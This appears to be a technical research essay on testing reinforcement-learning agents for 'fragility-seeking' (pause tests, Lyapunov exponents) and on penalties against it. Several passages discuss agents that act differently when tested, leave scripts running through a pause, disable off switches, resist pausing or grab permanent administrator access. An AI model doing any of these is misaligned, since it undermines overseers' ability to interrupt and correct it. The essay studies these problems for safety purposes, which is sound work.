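An agent may be in an unstable state simply because its task puts it there. A test for fragility-seeking therefore has to show that the agent enters or stays in such states more than a similar agent that does the same task equally well. This protocol has six steps:

1. Fix the task, the null action and the safe limits.
2. Record the states the agent visits.
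3. Estimate local Lyapunov exponents in those states.
4. Pause the agent at random times and record the time to failure.
5. Do the same with a comparison agent that gets no reward for keeping its options open.
6. Vary the noise, the horizon and the strength of the actions, and check whether the preference changes as the theory predicts.

Researchers have measured Lyapunov exponents for trained agents, and a few have come close to step 5 by training pairs of agents. The pause test and the protocol as a whole are proposals.

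### Setting up and recording

Developers should write down the safe limits before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick a limit that makes the agent look safe.

The recording should include the full state of the simulation, the agent's actions and the random disturbances, so that the tester can restart the simulation from any moment. Some runs should start in a stable state, to show whether the agent seeks out an unstable one, and others in an unstable state, to show whether it stays there when its task would let it leave.

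### Estimating exponents from paired runs

The test needs open-loop exponents, which leave out the agent's reactions. One way to get them is to replay the recorded actions in a copy of the simulation that starts in a slightly different state, and measure how fast the copy drifts from the original.

A system with *n* state variables has *n* exponents, and the standard way to find them all is an algorithm that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* describes a version with one reference run and several displaced runs. Adapted to recorded actions, it works as follows:

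1. Start *n* copies of the simulation, each displaced from the reference run by a small distance *ε* in its own direction, with all the directions at right angles.
2. Run everything for a short interval *τ* with the recorded actions and disturbances.
3. Subtract the reference state from each displaced state and divide by *ε*. This gives the vectors *w*₁ to *w*ₙ.
4. Make the vectors perpendicular again, and record the length *γ*ₖ of each one.
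5. Shorten or lengthen each vector to 1, restart the copies at a distance *ε* from the reference run in these new directions, and go back to step 2.

The formulas for steps 4 and 5, as Skokos's review *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) gives them, are

$$u_k = w_k - \sum_{j<k} \langle w_k, \hat w_j\rangle\, \hat w_j, \qquad \gamma_k = \lVert u_k \rVert, \qquad \hat w_k = \frac{u_k}{\gamma_k}$$

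The sum removes the part of each vector that lies along the earlier ones. After *M* intervals, the exponents are

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{M\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \gamma_{k,i}$$

Restarting the copies keeps the displacements small. Without restarts, a one-meter pendulum displaced 0.0001 radians from upright would be half a radian away within three seconds, and the measured growth rate would no longer be the rate near the upright position.

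The order of the operations also matters. The algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues print records the vectors' lengths after the whole re-orthogonalization step. If that step also rescales the vectors to length 1, every recorded logarithm is zero. If it doesn't, the program counts early growth again at every later step.

If the simulator can calculate Jacobians, the tester can multiply the vectors by them instead of running displaced copies. Skokos's review describes this method as more reliable and efficient. Logs from a real system are harder to use because the agent was reacting the whole time, so comparing similar moments in the logs gives closed-loop exponents. To get open-loop exponents, the tester would first have to learn a model of how the system responds to actions.

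Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, give a shortcut for testers who need only the sum of the positive exponents. It updates a matrix *S* at each step, starting from the identity matrix *I*:

$$r_t = \ln\det\left(S_t + J_t^{\top}J_t\right), \qquad S_{t+1} = I - J_t\left(S_t + J_t^{\top}J_t\right)^{-1}J_t^{\top}$$

*J*ₜ is the Jacobian at step *t*. Over a long run, half the average of *r*ₜ approaches the sum of the positive exponents per step, and computing it requires no re-orthogonalization. In the one-dimensional system from earlier, this half-average approaches 0.18 for *m* = 1.2 and 0 for *m* = 0.8. Over the first 10 steps, it is 0.24 and 0.05, so short runs overstate the instability.

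Before using either method on an agent, the tester can check the program on a system whose exponents are known. Shah, Chung and colleagues used the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of convection with a positive exponent of 0.906 per second.

### What exponents have shown about trained agents

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured exponents for three kinds of trained agents on seven simulated control tasks. They displaced each state variable by 0.0001, re-orthogonalized every 10 steps, ran each test for 1,000 steps, and averaged over 20 starting states. The SAC and TD3 agents had negative exponents on the simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. On the walking and running tasks, all three kinds had positive exponents. In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees made the run clearly different after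 50 steps, although the agent performed well on average.

These are closed-loop exponents, so they don't show whether the agent is holding something up. The balanced pole came out as stable, even though it would fall if someone paused the agent.

The study also included a controller that did nothing. Its largest exponent was zero on every task, even the balancing task, where the pole presumably fell at the start. The fall would have taken up only a small part of the 1,000 steps, so it would have barely affected the average. A test for fragility-seeking therefore needs to estimate the exponent separately for each short stretch of a run.

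In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) calculated exponents from neighboring runs and combined them with maps of where the runs ended. They found serious flaws in agents that looked successful by reward alone. The flaws they looked for included traps, which are places away from the goal where an agent gets stuck.

But they treat high exponents next to an obstacle as a good sign. If an agent steers firmly around an obstacle, two runs that start close together may pass on opposite sides and separate quickly. A high closed-loop exponent can therefore mean the agent is avoiding danger.

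### Pausing the agent

For the pause test, the tester copies the simulation at random times and runs the time-to-failure simulation described earlier on each copy, up to a set time limit. The original run continues, so the agent can't learn from the pauses or prepare for them.

Some copies won't fail before the maximum time, so they have no failure time to average. It is better to report the share that fail within one second, ten seconds and so on.

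An agent that scores high on the pause test but not on the exponents may be close to danger without being in an unstable state. For example, a car driving straight toward a wall at a steady speed has an exponent of about zero, because a second car that starts a meter behind stays a meter behind. If the null action lets the car coast, the car hits the wall soon after a pause begins. Conversely, a balanced pendulum with a good fallback controller has a positive open-loop exponent but may never fail.

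### Choosing the comparison agent

The comparison agent should have the same body, training method and amount of training as the tested agent, but its only reward should be the task reward. The two agents' task scores should also differ by no more than a small margin that the developers set in advance. If both agents then balance a pole because that is the task, their behavior doesn't differ, and the balancing isn't fragility-seeking.

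Shah, Chung and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward only for moving forward quickly, and it scooted along the ground at 4.4 meters per second with its torso at a height of 0.46 meters. They trained another agent first on a reward for open-loop instability and then on both rewards together. It ran upright at 4.5 meters per second with its torso at 1.19 meters.

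The two agents were about equally fast, but the upright one would presumably fall over when paused, while the other was already near the ground. If the task is only to move forward, the upright agent is more fragile than the task requires. But the researchers wanted an upright gait, and their full hand-designed reward favors one. The upright agent scored 0.60 on that reward, and the other scored 0.10. The same behavior can count as fragility-seeking or as good work, depending on how the developers defined the task.

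Agents with similar scores can also have very different exponents. In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) trained agents normally, then trained them further to follow the most successful of their own earlier runs. For a simulated walking humanoid trained with SAC, the average reward changed little, from 920 to 940, while the largest exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003. The results for PPO, another standard algorithm, show at most about a threefold reduction, and a slight increase on one task, although the paper describes a roughly tenfold reduction for both algorithms.

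This method would not produce a good comparison agent for our purpose. It improves how well the agent recovers, but both humanoids walk upright and would fall if paused. The further training also copies one of the original agent's runs, including any unnecessary unstable states in it. A comparison agent should instead learn the task from scratch.

Agents with ordinary goals have no separate reward for keeping options open, so developers cannot test them by removing it. Developers could instead train many agents on the same task in different ways, then pick out those that match the tested agent's score but last longest when paused. These agents would show how little upkeep is needed to reach that score, though an agent nobody has trained might need even less.

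### An invented example

Suppose a tester pauses each of two agents 200 times, and the pauses are independent. The tested agent's system fails within one second in 120 cases, or 60 percent. The comparison agent's system does so in 20 cases, or 10 percent. These numbers are invented. The difference and its 95 percent interval are

$$0.60 - 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} = 0.50 \pm 0.08$$

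The difference is 50 percentage points, with an interval of about 42 to 58.

This holds only if the pauses are independent. If the tester took ten pauses from each of 20 runs, pauses from the same run would tend to have similar results, and a within-run correlation of 0.5 would widen the interval to about 31 to 69. The interval also covers only these two trained agents. Retraining the same kind of agent can give a different result, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several separately trained copies of each. Young and Pugeault trained three copies of every agent in both of their studies, which is few for this purpose.

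Even a large difference doesn't prove that the agents prefer different states. Suppose both agents hold a one-meter pendulum upright, and a lean of 0.5 radians counts as failure. One agent typically leaves the pendulum leaning by 0.05 radians, so it fails 0.96 seconds after it pauses. The other leaves it leaning by 0.01 radians and fails after 1.47 seconds. With a cutoff of one second, the first agent would always fail and the second never would, although they chose the same position and differ only in how precisely they balance. Comparing the exponents would show this, since they would be nearly the same for both agents.

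### Checking the result against the theory

If an agent prefers unstable states because they offer more options, the preference should weaken when those states no longer do, for example when process noise is strong or the motor is powerful. The tester can calculate the empowerment of the main states at each setting and record the expected result before running the test. An agent that plans as it acts can use the new settings immediately, while a trained agent usually has to be retrained. The tester has to make the same changes for the comparison agent, because a stronger motor may also make the task easier.

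*Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) describes a similar analysis of simulated vehicles steering toward a goal in a swirling current. When the researchers changed the planning horizon or the penalty for using the motor, the boundaries where neighboring vehicles separated moved. This shows that such settings affect the exponents. It doesn't show that they affect a preference for options, because the vehicles were trying to reach a goal rather than keep their options open.

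If the preference stays the same at settings where unstable states offer no extra options, it probably has another cause, such as avoiding a failure angle. An environment with no unstable equilibrium is also a useful control. In one such environment, the agent that Shah and Tiomkin rewarded for instability mostly kept away from the walls. If the test detects fragility-seeking in an environment like that, the test is probably flawed.

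### Testing software agents

Exponents rarely suit software, so a test of a software agent would instead count the things the agent has set up that will end or go wrong unless it acts again by some deadline. Examples are seat holds, temporary logins and servers that need regular restarts. For each one, the tester records the deadline, the harm from missing it, and whether the task still needs the item. If the tested agent keeps renewing holds on six flights while a customer decides on a date, and a comparison agent holds two and books equally good trips, the four extra holds are a sign of fragility-seeking.

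The pause test works much as before. The tester saves a copy of the whole environment, stops the agent, and keeps the other programs and simulated users running. The tester checks whether the environment is still within the safe limits after a minute, an hour and a day. This is difficult if the agent uses outside services that the tester can't copy, such as an airline's booking system. The tester would then need to simulate those services or rely on the count.

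The test should specify whether a pause also stops processes the agent started. For example, an agent might have written a script that renews its seat holds automatically. If the pause stops only the agent, nothing lapses and the agent looks safe, but if it stops the script too, every hold lapses. Running the test both ways shows how much depends on the agent's decisions and how much on processes it left running. I know of no published test that has done this or counted commitments in this way.

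### What can go wrong

**Chaotic surroundings.** An agent in turbulent water will have high exponents whatever it does. Krishna and colleagues calculated exponents for objects that drifted with the current and vehicles that steered, which helps separate the effects of the water and the steering. The tested agent and the comparison agent should therefore face the same surroundings. The tester can also limit the initial displacements to directions the agent can push, as in the control Lyapunov exponents of Tiomkin and colleagues. If the exponents are high overall but low in those directions, the agent probably can't use the instability.

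High exponents can also come from wild movement. Shah, Chung and colleagues found that agents could collect their instability reward by spinning a pendulum freely or thrashing a hopping robot around. They prevented this by adding friction to the joints, but a tester who did the same would change the system being tested. A better option is to look at recordings of the states with the highest exponents.

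**The window can be too short.** *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* defines the Lyapunov time as one divided by the largest exponent. For the upright one-meter pendulum this is 0.32 seconds, so a one-second window is long enough to show clear growth. For the database errors that doubled every hour, a ten-minute window would show growth of only 12 percent, which noise could easily hide. Skokos's review explains that, without exponential growth, the estimate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the window's length. For a weakly unstable system, the estimate looks the same at first and only later levels off above zero. The tester can therefore keep doubling the window to see whether the estimate levels off, as long as the agent is still in the state of interest.

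The choice of algorithm also matters more over short windows. *On the Stability of the Euler-Poisson Dark-Fluid Model* (2026), a paper on cosmology, notes that the re-orthogonalization estimate and one based on singular values agree only in the long run. For the upright pendulum over half a second, with velocity scaled as described below, singular values give 3.1 per second. Re-orthogonalization gives 2.4 if the first displacement is in the angle, because the vector takes time to turn toward the direction of fastest growth. Starting the calculation half a second earlier in the recording, and discarding the extra half second, raises this result to 3.1.

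**The choice of coordinates.** Exponents measured over a short time depend on the units and coordinates, sometimes greatly, as Thiffeault explains in *Differential Constraints in Chaotic Flows on Curved Manifolds*. This dependence disappears over an unlimited time. The table shows the largest exponent of a frictionless one-meter pendulum over half a second, calculated from singular values.

| How distance is measured | At the top | At the bottom |
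|---|---|---|
| Radians and radians per second count equally | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Velocity is first divided by 3.13 | 3.1 | 0 |

With the first measure, a pendulum hanging safely at rest appears strongly unstable, because a small change in angle becomes a numerically larger change in velocity as it swings. Over five seconds, the same measure gives 3.2 at the top and at most 0.23 at the bottom. The tester should choose the scaling before the test, use it for both agents, and check that another reasonable scaling gives the same ranking. Pause tests don't depend on the scaling, because the time to failure depends only on the safe limits.

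**An agent that behaves differently when tested.** Copying the simulation hides the pauses from the agent, but a capable agent might still recognize that it is in a simulation and avoid unstable states there. The tester can compare the states recorded in the test with those in ordinary use. For software agents, the tester can count commitments from ordinary work logs, without a test environment. An overseer could also pause the agent without warning during real work, with a fallback ready and only where a failure would do little harm. This would leave the most dangerous states untested, because nobody could responsibly pause the agent there.

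## Penalizing fragility-seeking in training, and what the penalties break

If a test finds fragility-seeking, developers can retrain the agent with a reward function that penalizes unstable states. They can also restrict which states it may enter or give it a different objective. Researchers have tested some of these methods, but mostly in grid worlds and to prevent other problems, such as an agent breaking vases. Using them on an agent that balances something is still largely a proposal.

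### Subtracting the positive exponents

The most direct method turns the reward of Nguyen and colleagues, who paid agents for instability, into a penalty:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i(s)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the agent's usual reward, the *λ*ᵢ are open-loop exponents, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

For a one-meter pendulum at the top, the sum is 3.13 per second. When the pendulum hangs, the exponent is about zero. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per second for balancing and nothing for hanging. Balancing is then worth 1 − 3.13*β* per second, so the agent abandons the task once *β* exceeds about 0.32. If no task requires balancing but the agent values the extra options at the top at 0.2 per second, it stops balancing once *β* exceeds about 0.06. With any *β* between these two values, the agent still balances for the task but doesn't balance without one.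 At *β* = 0.1, balancing is worth 0.69 per second with the task and −0.11 per second without it.

The usable range depends on the system and on how developers measure the exponent.

| Case | Idle balancing stops above | Task balancing stops above |
|---|---|---|
| One-meter rod, as above | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Rod of a quarter of a meter | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| One-meter rod, logarithms to base 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
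| One-meter rod, half-second window, unscaled velocity | 0.11 | 0.53 |

Nguyen and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so anyone who copies their code has to rescale *β*. In the last case, the hanging pendulum also appears unstable, so letting the rod down reduces the agent's penalty by less. A more basic difficulty is that, with *β* = 0.2, an agent would balance the long rod but drop the short one, although both tasks give the same reward. A single *β* for many tasks will rule out the fastest-moving ones first.

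The penalty accumulates every second, so the agent also has a reason to leave an unstable state by the quickest route, which may be a crash. Suppose an aircraft with the X-29's highest modeled growth rate, 5.2 per second, needs ten minutes to land. With *β* = 0.1, the agent would accumulate a penalty of about 312 while landing, but a crash would stop the penalty at once. Developers would have to penalize a crash by more than that.

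The closest published test penalizes a different kind of instability. Young and Pugeault worked with Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and practices inside it. From each state, their version imagines three possible futures. It then adds a penalty for how far apart they are:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\bigr]$$

*S*ₜ stands for the three predicted states at step *t*, and *H*ₜ for the model's three internal descriptions of them. The penalty lowered the largest exponent on six of seven simulated tasks, although the exponent stayed positive on six. The largest drop, from 0.169 to 0.065, was for a walker that had to stand still. Its reward fell by about 1 percent, compared with 8 percent on a running task. When the researchers added noise to the agents' observations, the penalized agents did better than ordinary Dreamer agents on four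 of six tasks and about as well on the other two.

But the imagined futures include the agent's own corrections, so this penalty measures closed-loop instability, which is low for a pole the agent balances firmly. This version makes agents steadier without discouraging them from balancing.

### Pausing the agent during training

Developers could instead penalize what happens when the agent stops. At random moments in training, the program runs the pause test on a copy of the simulation and subtracts the resulting harm from the agent's reward in the original run. On average, the agent receives

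$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \kappa\,h(s)$$

where *h(s)* is the expected harm after a pause in state *s*, and *κ* is a weight. If the program makes one copy per second on average and subtracts 0.5 for every fall, balancing for the task in the example above still earns 0.5 per second, while idle balancing loses 0.3.

This penalty depends on harm rather than speed, so a falling crane is penalized more than a falling pencil. If a fallback controller catches the pendulum, the agent receives no penalty. Like the pause test, the method works for software and covers dangers that exponents miss.

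Agents could learn to avoid the penalty without becoming safer to interrupt. If each copy runs for two seconds, an agent that leaves the pendulum leaning by 0.01 radians fails after 1.47 seconds and is penalized. An agent that balances it ten times as precisely avoids the penalty because it fails after 2.21 seconds, when the copy has already ended. A software agent could avoid the penalty with a script that keeps running during the pause. Developers should therefore vary the length of the copied runs and stop such scripts in some of them.

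Pausing the agent in the original run would be simpler, but the agent could then learn to avoid being paused. Orseau and Armstrong's fix prevents this by keeping interruptions from influencing what the agent learns, but it would also keep the agent from learning what it is meant to learn from the pauses. Pausing only copies of the agent avoids this conflict because the agent can't reduce the penalty by preventing a pause.

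An agent trained on pauses has also practiced for the pause test, so a good result on that test means less. Developers can reserve some kinds of pauses for testing. The whole method is a proposal.

### Penalizing empowerment

If an agent enters unstable states to gain options, a developer might discourage this by subtracting a multiple of its empowerment from its reward, giving *r* − *μC(s)*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers such a penalty as a way to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot would ideally not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. The paper concludes that the idea "would not quite work", for several reasons.

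Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent only 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even though the notes may change nothing else. Penalizing empowerment can also encourage destruction. An agent that could break a vase has one more option than an agent without a vase, so it can lower its empowerment by breaking the vase now.

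The vase problem also arises with the pendulum. In the cart experiment of Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment fell to zero once the pole leaned too far for the motor to affect where it ended up. An agent penalized for every bit of empowerment therefore has a reason to push the pole past that angle. The penalty also applies in harmless places with many options, such as the middle of a room, so the agent has a reason to prefer dead ends.

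The penalty also discourages instability inconsistently. In the one-dimensional system from earlier, the unstable version offers 2.26 bits more than the stable one when there is no process noise, but only 0.10 bits more when the noise is strong. With strong noise, the penalty would hardly distinguish the two versions, although a pause is at least as dangerous as it is without noise.

Later papers repeat the objections and add to them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions penalizing only the irreversible or "destructive" part of empowerment. Penalizing losses of empowerment instead doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent can lose one option and gain another without changing the total. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative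 reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase.

### Penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

Two related methods look at which options change, not just how many there are. In attainable utility preservation, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for changing how well it could:

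$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - w\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*Q*ᵢ*(s,a)* is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and acted optimally afterward. ∅ means doing nothing, and *w* is the penalty's weight.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all *N* states of the environment:

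$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\bigl(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is a baseline state, and *R(s;x)* measures how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. Unlike attainable utility preservation, this penalty doesn't apply to gains in reachability.

Turner and colleagues tested both in five small grid worlds, where the agent could cause side effects such as permanently trapping a crate in a corner. An ordinary agent caused the unwanted side effect in three of the worlds. Attainable utility preservation got the best result in all five, using 30 random auxiliary functions, and a simpler version needed only five functions to avoid trapping the crate. In this version, however, the agent never reached its goal when *w* was above 1, because reaching it ended the run and removed every auxiliary opportunity. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner,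 Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that, in larger environments, a single random function was enough to avoid many side effects.

One of the five worlds had an off switch that the agent could disable. Shutdown takes away almost every opportunity, so a penalty that counts only losses gives an agent no reason to accept being switched off, and relative reachability failed this test as a result. Attainable utility preservation also counts gains, so disabling the switch incurred a large penalty and the agent left it alone. That is useful for an agent whose overseer might want to pause it, but these worlds contained nothing that had to be kept in balance.

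### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline near the top

Both methods compare the agent's behavior with doing nothing. Doing nothing is harmless in most grid worlds, but it lets an upright pendulum fall. The result of the comparison depends on how long the imagined agent does nothing.

| Baseline | What the balanced pendulum is compared with | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state, if that was upright | An upright pendulum | The agent pays for lowering it |
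| Doing nothing since the start | A hanging pendulum | The agent pays for as long as it balances |
| Doing nothing for one step | Almost the same pendulum | Balancing costs almost nothing |
| One step, then both versions do nothing | Two falling pendulums | The cost depends on when the comparison is made |

Suppose the pendulum is at rest, leaning 0.01 radians, and the agent corrects it by applying the full torque of 1 newton-meter for 0.02 seconds. Compared with doing nothing, the push changes the lean by only about 0.0002 radians by the end of that step. A one-step penalty would therefore be nearly the same whether or not the agent corrected the lean.

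Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues deal with such delayed effects by letting both versions continue without further action. For the pendulum, the penalty then depends on when the versions are compared. The motor can save the pendulum until about 0.74 seconds without the push and until about 1.05 seconds with it. A comparison at 0.9 seconds therefore penalizes the agent for the correction, because only the pushed pendulum can still be saved. The penalty is much smaller at 0.5 seconds, when both are recoverable, and at 1.5 seconds, when both are lost. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, which smooths the effect but still includes the period when the penalty is high.

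If the baseline is an agent that has done nothing since the start, the penalty depends on whether the fall is permanent. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, one that gives 1 per second for an upright pendulum and one that gives 1 per second for a fallen one, with a discount of 0.99 per second. If a fallen pendulum stays down, the agent stops idle balancing once *w* exceeds about 0.20 and abandons the balancing task above about 0.98. If the motor can swing it back up in 13 seconds, those limits rise to about 2.6 and 13, because most opportunities remain after a fall. The method could therefore discourage pointless balancing where a fall can't be undone. But this baseline also gives agents a reason to undo their own work. In one test, agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke, as it would have without them. An agent that received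 a single reward for catching a falling pole might likewise let it fall afterwards.

A side-effect penalty that compares outcomes with inaction can also miss damage when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always means a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. One inference is that an agent could lower its penalty by moving somewhere that inaction would be disastrous, because almost anything it does there would be mild by comparison. A penalty meant to make agents cautious could therefore make unstable states more attractive.

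*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that has accelerated toward a red light with a pedestrian in the road. The one-step baseline penalizes the agent for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on brings no further penalty, while stopping probably would. Krakovna suggests returning to a baseline of inaction from the start and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it has less reason to undo the task.

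Another solution is to replace inaction with a sensible routine. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road when driving, though they say such a routine is hard to define for every task. Amodei and colleagues point out that stopping suddenly isn't passive for a robot carrying a heavy box, and suggest using a policy already known to be safe. For a pendulum, the obvious candidate is the fallback controller that lowers it gently, but nobody has tested combining this controller with a penalty.

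Overman and Bayati (2026) tested a related penalty on language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They adjusted the penalty's weight after each outcome and kept violations close to a chosen rate. Their guarantee requires the most cautious setting to be safe, but "do nothing" would not be safe for a pendulum near the top of its swing.

### Keeping the agent where a fallback can recover

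An agent will still take a penalized action if the reward outweighs the penalty. A hard limit instead rules out any action that could take the system into a state the fallback can't handle. Before each action, a separate program predicts the next state, allowing for plausible disturbances. If the predicted state is outside the limit, the fallback takes over.

For the pendulum, with lean *θ*, angular velocity *ω*, growth rate *λ* and a fallback that reacts after *τ* seconds, the condition is

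$$\left|\theta + \frac{\omega}{\lambda}\right| < \frac{u_{\max}}{mgL}\,e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

The fraction on the right is the largest lean the motor can hold, about 0.10 radians for a motor limited to 1 newton-meter. The exponential accounts for how much the lean grows during the delay. The limit is about 0.054 radians with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and 0.0045 radians, or a quarter of a degree, with a delay of one second. Many agents that balance well would fail to meet the one-second limit.

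The limit makes the agent safer to pause but doesn't stop it from seeking the top. An agent that keeps the pendulum within a twentieth of a radian of the top can stay there forever for no purpose. The limit may also prevent the agent from reaching the top. If a swinging rod could hurt someone, every position between the bottom and the top is unsafe, so the agent must stay at whichever end it started from.

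Krakovna and colleagues object that constraints are too inflexible as a general protection against side effects. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't break eggs to make an omelette, whatever the reward. They accept constraints when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but this exception doesn't cover unstable states that nobody anticipated.

### Rewarding people's options instead

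All these methods leave the agent with its original goal. Another approach is to have it care about the options of the people around it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using empowerment to guide a robot's self-preservation, its protection of a human partner and its response to that person's actions, partly because a kill switch can do harm when a robot has to keep acting to prevent damage. The paper presents the idea as a guide for behavior alongside the robot's main job, not as a complete account of robot ethics.

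A robot that maximizes a person's empowerment might put that person in an unstable position, much as the altruistic pendulum agent did when it helped its partner reach the top. The person could gain options that depend on continual help, and lose them if the help stopped.

In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the authors replace channel capacity with a measure of which goals a person can attain. If *C*₉ is the discounted probability that the person attains goal *g*, given how the person and the robot are likely to behave, the person's power is

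$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

They recommend *ζ* = 2, which favors reliable options over uncertain ones. The robot then combines the power of everyone affected:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

*I*ₕ is the power of person *h*, and a larger *ξ* gives more protection to people with the least power. With *ξ* = 2, if four people have 1 bit each, no gain to the other three can make up for taking away one person's only bit. The full objective also accounts for future power and favors futures in which power is steady and predictable.

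The preference for reliability discourages precarious positions. Suppose a robot can offer someone either three certain goals or eight that each succeed 60 percent of the time. Ignoring discounting, the three certain goals are worth 1.58 bits and the eight uncertain ones 1.53, so the robot prefers the three. Counting the goals regardless of reliability would give 1.58 and 3 bits.

But this measure includes the robot's help, so a person who depends completely on a very reliable robot still counts as powerful, and the robot may then object to being paused. Heitzig and Potham analyze this with a model in which a person has power *y* with the robot's help and *x* without it. They conclude that the robot will usually disable a button that would destroy it but leave a pause button working, unless people are too likely to press the pause button or depend on the robot too much. In their numerical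 example, with *y* = 100 and *x* = 90, the robot allows pausing if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11.

That figure doesn't follow from their objective. The proof enters power as *y*⁻ᶜ, where *c* is the product of two parameters for how strongly the robot avoids low power, while the objective itself requires 2⁻ᶜʸ. With the second expression, the robot leaves the pause button on rather than disabling both buttons only if the chance *p* of a pause at each step satisfies

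$$p < \frac{2^{c} - 1}{\gamma\left(2^{c(y-x)} - 1\right)}$$

Here *γ* is the robot's discount rate, 0.99 in the example. With *y* − *x* = 10, the limit is about 7 percent for *c* = 0.1 and 0.1 percent for *c* = 1. If the robot's help is worth 20 bits instead of 10, the limit for *c* = 0.1 falls to about 2 percent. A robot holding something up for a person may therefore resist a pause because the person would lose so much.

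Heitzig and Potham suggest a partial remedy: making the robot plan as if it might stop working at any step. Suppose eight goals each need ten steps of the robot's support, and the robot assumes a 5 percent chance of failing at each step. Each goal then has about a 60 percent chance of success, and the robot again slightly prefers three goals the person can attain alone. This resembles training with random pauses, except that the robot considers what people lose when it stops.

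The paper also predicts that such a robot would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, which could be impossible if the system would fail within a second or two. These predictions are theoretical, and the paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

### Lost agility and entrenched states

Penalizing instability sacrifices some of its benefits. In the one-dimensional system, moving the state by one unit over ten steps takes about 30 times as much effort in the stable version as in the unstable one. The X-29's designers accepted an unstable airframe to reduce drag. A two-legged robot that loses reward for instability may learn to crawl, as the simulated walker did when its only reward was for moving forward quickly. Developers can protect tasks that need agility by increasing their reward or reducing their penalty, but they have to know in advance which tasks those are.

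The penalties may also cause entrenchment, where agents move to stable states that are safe to pause but hard to reverse. For example, the methods differ in how they treat a permanent administrator account. The comparison below is based on the methods' formulas, not on experiments.

| Method | Discourages idle balancing? | Even with a reliable fallback? | Discourages a permanent account? |
|---|---|---|---|
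| Positive exponents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random pauses | Yes | No | No |
| Empowerment penalty | If the top offers more options | If the top offers more options | Yes |
| Attainable utility, one-step baseline | Mainly on the way up | Mainly on the way up | Yes, when the agent creates it |
| Recovery limit | Only by forbidding it | No | No |

For human-empowerment objectives, the answer depends on whether people gain or lose options through the account.

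Random pauses could encourage entrenchment. If a login expires during a pause and the agent's work fails, the agent can avoid the penalty by creating a permanent account. Adding attainable utility preservation, with the fallback controller's behavior as the baseline instead of inaction, would penalize creating that account. Nobody has tested the two penalties together, and their weights could be hard to set because the pause penalty encourages the lasting access that attainable utility preservation penalizes. An overseer could reduce this conflict by providing a one-day login that only the overseer can renew or revoke. The agent's work would then survive a short pause, and its access would expire during a long one.
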